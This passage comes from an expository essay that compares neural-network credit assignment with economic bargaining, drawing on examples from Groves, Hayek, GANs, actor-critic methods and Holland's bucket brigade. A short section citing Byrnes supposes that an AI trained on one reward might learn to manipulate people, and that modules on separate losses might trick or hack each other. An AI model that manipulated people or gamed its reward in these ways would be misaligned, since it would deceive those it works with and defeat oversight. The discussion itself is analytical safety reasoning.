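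Training the trade network on the total gain is a problem of this kind. The best rules depend on how much the modules can send. Suppose that each can send only one bit, a yes or a no, to a third module that makes the trade if both answers are yes. The buyer module says yes when *v* is at least *a*, and the seller module when *c* is at most *b*. A trade then happens with probability (1 − *a*) × *b*. When it does, the value averages (1 + *a*)/2 and the cost averages *b*/2, so

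expected gain = (1 − *a*) × *b* × (1 + *a* − *b*)/2

The buyer module should say yes when *v* exceeds the average cost in cases where the seller module says yes, so *a* = *b*/2. The same reasoning for the seller module gives *b* = (1 + *a*)/2. Solving the two equations gives *a* = 1/3 and *b* = 2/3. Both modules then say yes with probability 4/9, and the average gain when they do is 1/3, so the expected gain is 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148.

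Gradient descent can reach these thresholds. If both start at 1/2, the expected gain is 1/8, and its slope is −1/8 for *a* and +1/8 for *b*. Training therefore lowers *a* and raises *b* until they settle at 1/3 and 2/3. In practice a developer would smooth the thresholds, as with the ask and the offer. The table compares this arrangement with others and gives the best rule for each.

| What the modules send | Best rule | Expected gain | Share of first-best |
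| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Always trade, or never | 0 | 0% |
| One bit from the buyer module to a third module | Trade if *v* is at least 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 75% |
| One bit from each module to a third module | Trade if *v* is at least 1/3 and *c* at most 2/3 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 | 89% |
| One bit from the buyer module to the seller module, which decides | If *v* is at least 1/2, trade when *c* is at most 3/4; otherwise when *c* is at most 1/4 | 5/32 ≈ 0.156 | 94% |
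| Exact values from both to a third module | Trade if *v* exceeds *c* | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 100% |

One bit sent to the seller module does better than two bits sent to a third module, because the seller module can use the exact value of *c* in the decision. The limit on the network therefore depends on which module makes the decision as well as on how much the modules send.

Self-interested traders can't achieve an average total gain above 9/64, about 0.141, however long they talk. Two modules that send one bit each do better if both are trained on the total gain, but they make different mistakes. When *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the modules trade and self-interested traders don't. When *v* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.6, the modules also trade, at a loss of 0.2 that self-interested traders would have avoided. The network makes bad trades like this about 6% of the time and misses good ones about 11% of the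 time, but these errors are all small.

People could not use the same thresholds without help. Self-interested traders need an average difference of at least 1/2 between value and cost, and these thresholds give only 1/3. An outsider could persuade people to use them by charging the buyer 1/3 and paying the seller 2/3, but would have to supply the missing 1/3 in every trade.

Arrow works through a case in which a team loses much more. Several managers each control one resource. One unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource, and whatever a manager keeps back has a smaller value in another use. If they all knew every manager's supply, each would contribute as much as the supply of the scarcest resource. But each knows only their own supply, and Arrow proved that the best rule is then for every manager to contribute their whole supply up to a common cap and keep the rest for other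 uses.

Suppose there are two resources, each equally likely to have any supply from 0 to 1 and worth 1/4 per unit elsewhere. Arrow's formula then gives a cap of 1/2. With that cap, joint production adds 5/48, about 0.104, to what the resources would earn separately. If the managers had complete information, it would add 1/6. The team therefore loses more than a third of the possible gain, even though everyone is honest and has the same aim.

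A brief exchange can sometimes do nearly as well as complete communication. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied managers of many enterprises who need a scarce resource from a single resource manager. They set incentives aside and imagined a systems engineer programming a computer for each manager and connecting the computers through channels of limited capacity. The resource manager sends out one price, and each enterprise manager replies with a demand. This exchange did as well as sending the resource manager full details of every enterprise's production. Its percentage loss compared with complete communication shrinks to zero as the number of enterprises grows.

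Both results assume that output is a quadratic function of the decisions, although Groves and Radner report approximate versions for other cases. They also found that the best decisions for the enterprise managers to make don't maximize profits at any price shared by all enterprises. So a team can coordinate through prices even when its members have no reason of their own to make the decisions that are best for the team.

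The engineer calculates the best rules, which can be very hard. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that simple linear rules are optimal when the unknowns follow bell curves and the loss is quadratic. The paper also reports that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the general problem is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient method solves every case.

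### Planners who lack the information

Critics of central planning have long argued that a planner can't get the necessary information. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that economists had worked out mathematically what an efficient allocation must look like, but argued that the facts a planner would need are scattered among many people. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle this week, and the people who have it can use it only if they make the decisions themselves or actively cooperate in them. Prices let them act on it without knowing much else. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that some of it is now worth more elsewhere, and the higher price is enough to make them economize.

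Albrecht (2023) writes in *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* that more computing power would not answer this argument. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s counted how many numbers a procedure must announce before each person can confirm that their part of an outcome suits them. They proved that no procedure with efficient outcomes needs fewer numbers than a competitive market. People also have tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words and so couldn't send to a planner even if they wanted to. Albrecht treats incentives, such as the temptation to understate what a shared good is worth, as a separate problem.

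For a network in training, most of the information problem disappears too. The program has every intermediate value, so it doesn't need to limit messages. Tacit knowledge isn't an obstacle, because gradient descent changes a part directly and nobody has to describe what the part has learned. Hayek's argument still applies to facts that the training data don't contain, such as an input that first appears at run time. Gradient descent can't use those facts, so it can only prepare rules for the modules that will receive them. Those modules then respond to the facts directly, as Hayek thought people on the spot should.

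The brain may contain a planner with less access than this. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a planner that divides a fixed supply of processing resources among three brain systems. One system handles a basic motor task, and the planner knows how much that system needs. The other two handle cognitive tasks such as vision or language, and only they have information about their needs. Each system's payoff depends only on its own task. The planner tries to maximize the sum of the three performances, and it has no money to reward honest requests.

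In a simplified version with one cognitive system, suppose the motor system needs the entire supply of 1 unit and the cognitive system is equally likely to need any amount from 0 to 1. Each system's loss is the square of its shortfall. A coordinator that could see the cognitive system's need would split the shortfall evenly by giving it half of what it needs. If the coordinator applied this rule to requests, a cognitive system that needed 0.4 would request 0.8 and get all it needed. The coordinator's best rule is to grant requests in full up to a cap of 1/3. The average total loss is then 5/27, or about 0.185, compared with 1/6 if the coordinator could see the need.

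In the full model, each cognitive system has a guaranteed minimum, and it gets more only if the other leaves part of its own minimum unused. Alonso and colleagues show that a simple process produces this allocation. The systems draw resources until they have enough, and the coordinator decides whether to supply more. Under this allocation, a person performs perfectly on easy tasks and badly on hard ones. A fully informed coordinator would instead leave every system a little short. Alonso and colleagues report that experiments on people doing two tasks at once fit the model's pattern.

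Alonso and colleagues base their assumption of private information on slow and selective transmission between brain areas, and their assumption of self-interest on neurons that respond only to features of their own task. They don't address why evolution produced this architecture. If the systems had been trained on a single loss covering all the tasks, the cognitive systems would have learned to request what they need, and the average cost in the simplified version would fall from 5/27 to 1/6.

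A cap is weak evidence of self-interest, because Arrow's honest managers also follow one. If one part of a network limits what it passes to another or accepts from it, the limit alone doesn't show whether the parts are competing or merely lack information about each other. To find out, a researcher has to check what trained the part that sends the request, and whether training could change how it sends requests.

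### Paying outside agents with gradients

An informed planner's methods don't work on agents whose parameters the planner can't adjust, but payments may work. Groves proved that the head of a firm can design pay so that managers of independent subunits send accurate information and make the best decisions for the whole firm, and that the head needs no extra information to do this. Each person is paid according to their effect on everyone else, so each person's total rises and falls with the group's total. In the trade, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. When *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.40, the seller receives 0.60, and each ends up with the whole gain of 0.20, so neither has a reason to lie. An outsider has to supply the missing 0.20. Averaged over all possible values and costs, this subsidy is 1/6, the amount Myerson and Satterthwaite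 calculated.

A single loss gives each part of a network the same kind of payoff without anyone having to fund it. Groves noted that a firm could come close to this with a simple profit-sharing plan, in which each employee receives a salary plus a share of the total result. The head of the firm needs to know only that result to run the plan, but can't tell from it who caused a failure. In a network, backpropagation supplies that information.

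*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) combines the two ideas for systems of separate agents, such as language-model planners and code interpreters. The planner can compute the system loss from the agents' actions, but each agent's own cost is available only to that agent. In each round, the planner uses backpropagation to compute the shadow price of each agent's action. The agent subtracts its marginal cost, the cost of doing slightly more of the action, and adjusts the action based on the difference. The prices guide the agents' actions and don't update any network's weights.

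The payment behind these prices, made once at the end, is

payment to an agent = −(system loss) + an amount the agent can't affect

The agent's payoff is this payment minus its private cost, so any change in its action raises the payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the global loss, which is the system loss plus all the private costs. Suppose that two agents must produce a total of 6, the system loss is the squared shortfall, and producing *x* costs an agent *x*². The global loss is lowest when each produces 2. The price and the marginal cost are then both 4, and the global loss is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If each agent instead bore half of the system loss, both would stop at 1.5 and the global loss would be 13.5.

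Grassi proved that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and that it is the global optimum, whatever the planner believes about the costs. The result requires a known system loss, continuous actions, and private costs that depend only on the agent's own action. The global loss must also be smooth and strictly convex in all the actions jointly, and its optimum can't lie on the boundary of the possible actions. If the agents all adjust at once, they converge only if their steps are small enough, and the planner needs a publicly known bound on the curvature of the private costs to choose the step size. In a simulation with a non-convex loss, the agents settled at a point 45% better than free-riding but 62% above the best possible loss.

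The mechanism is consistent with the theorem because it gives up the balanced budget. The payments need not add up to zero, and the planner has to cover the difference. In the example, if the amount the agents can't affect is zero, each agent pays the system loss of 4 on top of its cost of 4, and would rather not take part. A fixed payment of 8 to each agent would exactly offset this, but the planner would then spend 8 overall. Grassi notes that if the agents' costs have an upper limit, the planner can choose fixed amounts that secure voluntary participation, but this requires a larger budget. Grassi leaves the design of those amounts to later work.

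Grassi adds that if costs are public and the planner can assign actions, the mechanism has no informational advantage over ordinary distributed computation. The parts of a network trained on a single loss are in this situation. The mechanism is useful for agents that remain outside the planner's control and so keep some power to hold back.

The equilibrium result doesn't rule out every manipulation. Grassi doesn't analyse agents that try to influence the others' adjustments, for example by exaggerating how much effort a further improvement would take and stopping early. In the two-agent example, an agent can gain by doing this. If it stops at 1.2 instead of 2, the other agent responds by producing 2.4. The system loss rises to 5.76, but the first agent's cost falls to 1.44, so its total loss is 7.2 instead of 8. The other agent's total loss rises from 8 to 11.52, and the global loss rises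 from 12 to 12.96.

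## Looking for parts trained on different losses

A training program that can read and adjust every part of a network has access to all the information in those parts. But if the developer trains different parts on different losses, they can still work against each other. The developer has to specify these losses, so one can often find the split by reading the training code, before looking at how the network behaves.

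### What to look for in the code

The check is to list the loss terms whose gradients reach each group of parameters. If every parameter follows the gradient of the same total loss, the network has a single loss, even if that total has many terms.

Having several loss terms is weak evidence that parts of a network are trained on different losses. For example, a program might add an error for recognising objects in an image to an error for estimating their distances, then backpropagate the sum. The layers used only to estimate distance get their gradient from the distance error alone, but this equals the gradient of the sum because those layers don't affect the recognition error.

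A stop-gradient does split credit. In the chain of two modules, module A passes *h* to module B, which multiplies it to reach a target of 6, and the output error gave module A a slope of 8. With a stop-gradient on *h*, that error still adjusts module B, but module A learns only from whatever other loss the developer supplies. If that loss pulls *h* towards 2, module B learns to multiply by 3 and the output is right. If it pulls *h* towards 0, the output shrinks to 0 and the output loss rises from 8 to 18, even though module B follows its own gradient correctly throughout.

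Many programs also use separate optimizers, the pieces of code that apply the updates. Two optimizers can follow the same loss with different step sizes, so separate optimizers matter here only if they improve different quantities.

Agents with a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, often have parts trained on different losses, with gradients blocked between them. In *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), the program alternates between training the world model and the network that chooses actions, and no gradient passes between them in either direction. The agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) has a similar split. Its world model learns to predict the next observation, while the rest of the agent learns from actions and the rewards that followed. The program computes the world model's predictions without gradients.

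### Actors and critics

Reinforcement learning trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions. In actor-critic methods, the actor chooses the actions and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. If things turn out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor's choice more likely. The critic's loss is its prediction error. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the actor and critic learn entirely from situations that a world model predicts.

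The actor and critic can conflict over the layers they share, even though the critic gains nothing when the actor does badly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the critic's loss dominates, those layers may become good for predicting reward but poor for improving the actor's choices. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilize training.

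*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) explains why the actor and critic need different information. In its example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor needs to know only whether the next part is good, but the critic has to predict the total reward, which also depends on how many parts are left. The paper then compares an agent whose actor and critic share layers with one that has a separate network for each, using Procgen, a set of video games with many levels. The table shows how separating the networks changed the amount of information in the internal features.

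| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments follow each other | −96% | +324% |

Information about the level helps the critic but can hurt the actor, which may memorize the answer for each level. Garcin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between an agent's results on training levels and on new ones. The bound grows with the amount of information the actor's features contain about the level.

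Even when the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic still influences the actor, because the actor's updates use its predictions. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, noted that when the critic supplies only a baseline for comparison, even bad predictions leave the actor's average update correct. Garcin and colleagues found that in practice a separate critic tends to push the actor towards behaviour that makes the critic's own loss easier to reduce. This is probably because the algorithms they studied also use the critic's predictions in place of later rewards, so errors no longer cancel out. Some changes that made the critic more accurate kept the actor from reaching the best behaviour. The bargainer view predicts this kind of distortion, but it requires no strategy on the critic's part, because the critic's loss shapes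 the predictions that the actor learns from.

### Opposed losses

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the losses conflict by design. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator judges whether an image is real or came from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to judge correctly and the generator to make it judge wrongly.

Pfau and Vinyals describe systems like generative adversarial networks as several models that each have a "private loss function". "Private" here means that each model has its own loss, not that it has private information in the economist's sense. Only the discriminator receives real images, but the program backpropagates through the discriminator to train the generator, so what the discriminator has learned isn't hidden from the generator. The two conflict only because their losses differ.

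They also showed that a GAN is an unusual actor-critic system. Suppose an actor paints an image, and the environment randomly shows the critic either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 if the image is real, so nothing the actor paints can change it. The critic can't tell this from examples and learns which features go with a reward of 1. When the actor moves towards those features, the reward doesn't improve, and the critic learns to value them less. The actor and critic therefore undo each other's progress, although their losses are normally complementary.

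When parts of a network are trained on different losses, gradient descent can spiral away from a point where neither part can gain by moving. Suppose one part controls *x* and lowers the product *xy*, while another controls *y* and raises it. Neither can gain by moving when both numbers are zero. But if they start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and take steps of size 0.1, they circle that point and are 64% further from it after 100 steps. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. Under a single loss, the parts could not circle like this, because sufficiently small steps would keep lowering the loss.

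Developers steady GANs in many ways, such as pausing the training of whichever model is getting ahead or penalizing parameters that move far from their past average. The generator may also produce only a few kinds of image, and one remedy is to have the discriminator judge a whole batch at once. Developers accept these problems because the competition between the two models has an equilibrium where the generator's images match the real ones.

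### Several tasks in one network

Tasks that share a network's parameters may conflict even when the program has complete information. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a player. At every training step, the players bargain over one update to the shared parameters, which stay unchanged if the players don't agree. A task's utility is how fast the update lowers its loss.

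Navon and colleagues choose the update with John Nash's formula, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over the fallback. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. No other choice may make one player better off without making another worse off. The order of the players must not matter. Removing options that the players would not have chosen must not change the agreement. Multiplying one player's utility by a constant must not change it either. The researchers considered only the last condition unnatural for training but defended it, because otherwise the task with the largest gradient can dominate.

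Suppose a network has two shared parameters. The arrow (10, 0) points in the direction that lowers the first task's loss fastest, and (−0.6, 0.8) does the same for the second task. Their lengths, 10 and 1, show how fast each loss can fall. Gradient descent on the sum of the two losses follows the sum of the arrows, (9.4, 0.8). For two tasks, Nash's formula amounts to dividing each arrow by its length before adding, which gives (0.4, 0.8). The table shows how fast each loss would fall, as a share of its fastest possible rate, for a small step of the same length along each sum.

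| Update | First task | Second task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the two arrows | 99.6% | −53% |
| Nash's formula | 45% | 45% |

With the sum, the second task gets worse. With Nash's formula, both improve equally in proportion to what they could gain alone.

Human bargainers could manipulate this formula by misdescribing what they want, but the tasks can't, because the program computes every gradient itself. No gains are lost to dishonesty, so the method fits the planner view despite its name. Someone still has to choose how much each task's improvement counts. Navon and colleagues point out that when no task can improve without harming another, there is no clear way to choose between the possible compromises without added assumptions or preferences. They proved that their method reaches such a compromise if every loss is convex. Otherwise, they guarantee only that it reaches a point where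 the gradients can cancel out.

The benefits were large but uneven. On ten simulated robot tasks, a shared network succeeded 49% of the time with ordinary training and 91% with Nash's formula, while separate networks for each task achieved 90%. In predicting 11 properties of molecules, a shared network trained on the simple sum of the losses did on average 178% worse than separate networks, and one trained with the formula still did 62% worse. The method also has to compute each task's gradient separately. In the robot experiments, recalculating the weights only once every 100 steps cut the time per episode from 40.7 to 7.9 seconds but lowered the success rate to 87%.

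Later work changed the players or their bargaining weights. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives tasks unequal bargaining weights, which suits a network trained on some tasks only to help with another. In *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), the players are experts, sub-networks that each process some of the inputs, and the bargaining formula determines how to combine them. Here too, the method doesn't rely on the players to report information.

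### Why designers split credit

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) that a system which learns to act usually needs a separate part that learns to predict. A predictor gets its gradients directly from the outcome, which shows what the prediction should have been. An actor doesn't find out which of its actions caused a reward, since an action at time 12 may not be rewarded until time 32. It also doesn't find out what a different action would have earned. For example, a network that declines a trade when the value is 0.6 and the cost is 0.4 receives a reward of zero, which doesn't show that trading would have gained 0.20.

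The trade network has this difficulty when the reward comes from an outside world that the program can't differentiate, but not when the program contains a differentiable formula for the gain. Demski proposes learning to predict the reward first, then using the prediction to find gradients for the actions, as a critic does.

Readers objected that policy-gradient methods need no predictor. These methods give every action credit for whatever reward follows it, and the mistakes average out over many attempts. Demski accepted this, but replied that the estimates are much noisier and that the averaging seems to require the system to face the same situations repeatedly.

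On this view, the predictor must not learn from reward, because practical goals could corrupt it. Demski found this unsatisfying because it makes it hard to direct the predictor towards things worth predicting, and because it turns one agent into "two different consequentialist agents", one maximizing accuracy and the other utility. He called the post "slightly crazy" and described this part of the argument as conjecture.

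Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, gives more concrete cases in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). A young bird has to learn its song, so its brain should reward good singing. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it should practise. No obvious single reward does both jobs. Byrnes reports that birds evolved to send different reward signals to different brain areas. The area that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the area that decides whether to practise gets more when it sounds worse.

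Byrnes's other case, about wishful thinking, is a hypothetical man named Ned whose whole brain learns by backpropagation to make bad experiences less likely. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. The update makes camping less appealing, as intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes at the next scuttling sound or to classify a moving black shape as a spider. A stop-gradient between the bad experience and the visual system would prevent this, and the visual system could learn from prediction errors instead.

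The trade network would develop the same fault if its loss used the modules' reports instead of the true value and cost. Gradient descent would raise the buyer module's reported value and lower the seller module's reported cost, because both changes increase the measured gain regardless of what the trades were worth. A single loss keeps the parts' reports useful only if the developer measures the result independently of those reports.

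Byrnes would also use separate signals in an advanced AI that designs solar panels and talks to people about its work. If one reward trained both the planning and the choice of words, the system might learn to choose words that manipulate people into helping with its plan. Byrnes would rather train the word-choosing part only for clear and honest communication.

Byrnes admits that parts trained on different losses may "start trying to trick each other, or hack into each other". As an everyday example of conflict between parts, he describes turning back from a narrow footbridge that he knows is safe, because his brainstem reacts as if it were dangerous. He doesn't think conflict is inevitable, since a person can happily use a chess program whose only aim is to win at chess. He sees the danger in parts that are capable enough to pursue their own aims against the rest, and he suggests installing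 good motives before the planning part can undermine the others. He argues by analogy and offers no experiment in which such parts tricked each other.

### The trade with separate profits

When the buyer and seller modules each trained on their own profit with a fixed value and a fixed cost, their prices drifted apart until they seldom traded. If the value and cost vary from trade to trade, each module has to learn a rule for setting its price from its own value or cost. Suppose a sale happens whenever the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, at a price halfway between them.

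In the linear equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The asks are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid of *b* in this range wins a trade with probability 3/2 × (*b* − 1/4), and the average price is 3*b*/4 + 1/16, so

buyer's expected profit = 3/2 × (*b* − 1/4) × (*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16)

The buyer module's expected profit is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the value is 0.6, that bid earns an expected profit of 0.061. An honest bid of 0.6 would win more trades, but at higher prices, and would earn only 0.046. Gradient descent on the buyer module's profit therefore favours the lower bid. The seller module's best response works out the same way, so in this equilibrium the modules miss every trade worth less than 1/4 and reach only the second-best.

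*Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games* (Bichler, Kohring and colleagues, 2022) tested whether learning algorithms reach equilibrium. In one method, the researchers first trained a neural network for the buyer and another for the seller to bid honestly. The two networks then played each other repeatedly, and each followed an estimate of the gradient of its own profit. After 2,000 rounds of training, the networks no longer bid honestly, and in all ten runs their prices were close to the linear equilibrium, with a typical error of about 0.008. They achieved about 84% of the possible gain from trade.

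Their other algorithm allows only a limited set of values and prices. When it started near the linear equilibrium, it stayed there. From random starting points, it settled on rules with a few price steps, which were about nine times as far from the linear equilibrium. This can happen because the game has many equilibria. For example, the buyer may bid 0.5 whenever *v* is at least 0.5 and otherwise bid 0, while the seller asks for 0.5 whenever *c* is at most 0.5 and otherwise asks for 1. Neither can gain by changing, and the average gain is 1/8. If the single price is 0.9 instead, the rules are still in equilibrium, but the average gain is only 0.045, about a quarter of the first-best. Parts with separate profits can therefore lose much more than they would at the linear equilibrium, and the loss may depend on where training starts. Bichler and colleagues could prove convergence of their neural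 method only for very simple networks that start close enough to the linear equilibrium.

The program that ran these experiments had access to every value and cost, but it was instructed to raise two separate profits. Access to information is therefore not enough to avoid bargaining losses. When Bichler and colleagues switched to the payments of Groves's scheme, which needs an outside subsidy, the algorithms learned to bid almost honestly. The loss also shrank when the traders were risk-averse, because such traders care more about completing a trade than about getting a better price. At high levels of risk aversion, the neural method achieved over 99% of the possible gain.

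A programming mistake can have the opposite effect. In *Using neural networks to do my economics homework*, Hoagy (2020) trained two agents to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents refused to defect because Hoagy had forgotten to reset the gradients to zero before each step, which made them "completely altruistic".

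The likely explanation is that each agent's loss depends on both agents' choices, so backpropagating one agent's loss also produces a gradient for the other agent. Unless the code clears these gradients, they add up. Suppose the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both cooperate half the time, raising one agent's probability of cooperating changes its own payoff at a rate of −1.5 and the other's at a rate of +3.5. The sum is +2, so the accumulated gradient favours cooperation. After Hoagy corrected the code, the agents defected. Anyone checking a system for split credit should therefore look at how the code handles gradients as well as at the declared losses.

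### Hidden gifts

Systems often mix individual and common rewards. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), studied such a mixture in a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent receives 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1.0 once both doors are open. The agent that finds the key first must drop it after using it for either agent to earn the common reward. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key is not told whether the other has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift.

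The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, and a purely selfish agent would drop it to earn the extra 1.0. But none of the nine learning algorithms tested learned to do so reliably. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, in ten simulations with 32 copies of the environment. With every algorithm, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With some, the agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. With others, including several designed to work out how much each agent contributes to a team's reward, the agents even stopped opening their own doors. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

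The simplest actor-critic method succeeded much more often than chance when each agent also received a record of its last action, which let it connect the later reward with having dropped the key. The other algorithms given this record still failed, and the successful agents' results varied widely. Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction to the updates to account for how the collective reward depends on the other agent's changing behaviour. A version that each agent can compute from its own behaviour gave the steadiest results, but the agent has to know which part of the reward is collective. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the sign of this correction, the agents competed for the key and succeeded together less often.

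Malenfant and Richards also tried each reward alone, using the agents that had a record of their last action. With only the individual reward, the agents never opened both doors, as expected when nothing rewards sharing. With only the collective reward, they sometimes did, but far less often than with both rewards. A common payoff was not enough here because an agent that drops the key earns nothing until the other has found it and opened a door, which rarely happens early in training. Inside a network, backpropagation would compute how the drop affected the reward, but the program can't differentiate through the grid world, so the agents have to learn this by trial and error. An extra reward for dropping the key after use made them learn faster, but a penalty for holding on to it made them avoid the key altogether.

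## Training modules as buyers and sellers

The agents in the grid world received no reward when they dropped the key, so they rarely learned to do it. If the next agent to use the key had to pay the one that left it, the reward would have come sooner. Since the 1980s, researchers have built learning systems that work this way. Each module has its own account, pays for the chance to act, and collects money from the module that acts after it. The bargainer view is true of these systems by construction, and they have to use prices to assign credit to modules, where an ordinary network uses gradient descent.

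### The bucket brigade

In 1985 John Holland proposed the bucket brigade, a payment scheme for systems of simple if-then rules. Schmidhuber (1989) summarizes how it works in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*.

1. Every rule has a condition, a message and a strength, which works like a bank balance. When a message on a shared list meets the rule's condition, the rule makes a bid. The bid is its strength, times the number of details its condition specifies, times a small constant.
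2. The highest bidders post their messages on the list for the next step. Some messages cause an action, such as moving a robot.
3. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it.
4. When an outside critic judges an action useful, it adds to the strength of the rules active at that moment.

Suppose a robot follows three rules to deliver parcels. Rule A picks up the parcel when an order arrives. Rule B drives to the door when A signals that the robot has a parcel, and rule C hands the parcel over when B signals that the robot has arrived. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids 10% of its strength, and each delivery earns C a reward of 50. Rule A's payment leaves the system because an order from outside triggers the rule.

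| Run | A pays | B pays A | C pays B | A's strength afterwards | B's strength afterwards | C's strength afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.4 | 17.6 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Long run | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The strengths stop changing when each rule receives as much as it pays. All the bids are then 50, the amount a parcel on its way to the door will eventually earn, so the bids are shadow prices. Backpropagation computes all these prices in one backward pass, but here the reward's effect moves back only one rule per run. A gains nothing until the third run and needs 49 runs to pass a strength of 450.

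Schmidhuber pointed out that nobody had proved the bucket brigade must work.

### Rules that earn without contributing

Training modules as buyers and sellers often didn't work, because the payments rewarded parasites. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes these as rules that collected large payments by activating useful rules without contributing anything.

The parcel robot could acquire one, a rule P that reports a parcel when there is no order. B drives to the door, C tries to hand over a parcel that isn't there, and both pay their bids as usual, but no reward arrives. If half of all runs are false alarms, C earns 50 only every other run, and the bids of B and C settle at about 25. B then pays about 25 to A for each real parcel and to P for each imaginary one, so P earns as much as A. The strengths of A, B and C fall by about half, although those three rules behave exactly as before.

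B could stop this by paying only for real parcels. Demski says the problem proved so hard because the rules were supposed to be tiny fragments of a thought process, and deciding which rules deserve credit is itself complex.

Kenneth de Jong and others therefore gave up local payments. In their "Pittsburgh style" systems, unlike Holland's "Michigan style" ones, whole sets of rules compete, and each set succeeds or fails as a unit. A set that contains P wastes half its runs, so selection favours the same set without P, and P has no account of its own for collecting payments. Demski compares Michigan systems to a firm that promotes and fires individual employees, and Pittsburgh systems to customers choosing between whole firms.

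However, a score for the whole set of rules doesn't show which rule to change, just as the head of a firm with a profit-sharing plan can't tell from the total profit who caused a failure. Stacey (2004) notes in a dissertation on these systems that they tend to be slow because the genetic algorithm has to work with large structures. This approach also drops Holland's aim of learning while the system is in use.

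### Conserved money and property rights

Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade keeps the local payments of Holland's economy but prevents money from appearing out of nothing, which Holland's rules allowed. The total changes only when money enters as reward or leaves through the inputs.

Here artificial neurons replace the rules, and the weights on their connections replace the money. In each group of two or more neurons, only the one with the largest input becomes active. An active neuron takes a small fraction of the weight, 0.5% in the experiments, from the outgoing connections that led to the next step's winners. It divides this amount among the incoming connections that activated it, in proportion to their contributions. When the network gives a correct output, the connections into the active output neuron receive extra weight. The system is stable when every connection loses as much weight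 as it gains, just as the three rules were stable at their bid of 50.

Schmidhuber tested the method on XOR, a small problem in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network found solutions after about 155 presentations of each of the four input patterns, but most were brittle, and five more rounds of training could make them worse. Stable solutions took about 674 presentations per pattern. In a harder test, the network had to pass eight patterns through three groups of two neurons, which is just enough capacity to tell the patterns apart. It found solutions but no stable ones until Schmidhuber added a fourth group.

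He traced the brittleness to the payments. A neuron that loses a contest keeps its incoming weights, so a slight gain on another pattern can later make it win a close contest it should lose. He also doubted that the method follows the gradient of any sensible measure of overall error. Conserving money prevents inflation, but it doesn't ensure the money goes to the connections that deserve it.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. Its agents are small programs that trade a single good, the right to act on the world and collect any reward. The highest bidder buys this right from the current owner, acts, and then resells it. Rule P would do badly here. It would have to buy the right before it could do anything, and it could profit only by reselling it for more than it paid, to buyers that observe the world directly instead of a message about it.

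In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum writes that the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using an agent, and the auction then selects the agent with the highest estimate. A new agent can enter only if its expected earnings are higher than those of its direct competitors. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2001), Baum and Durdanovic started with random computer code and evolved an economy that solved almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

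### Second-price auctions for the right to act

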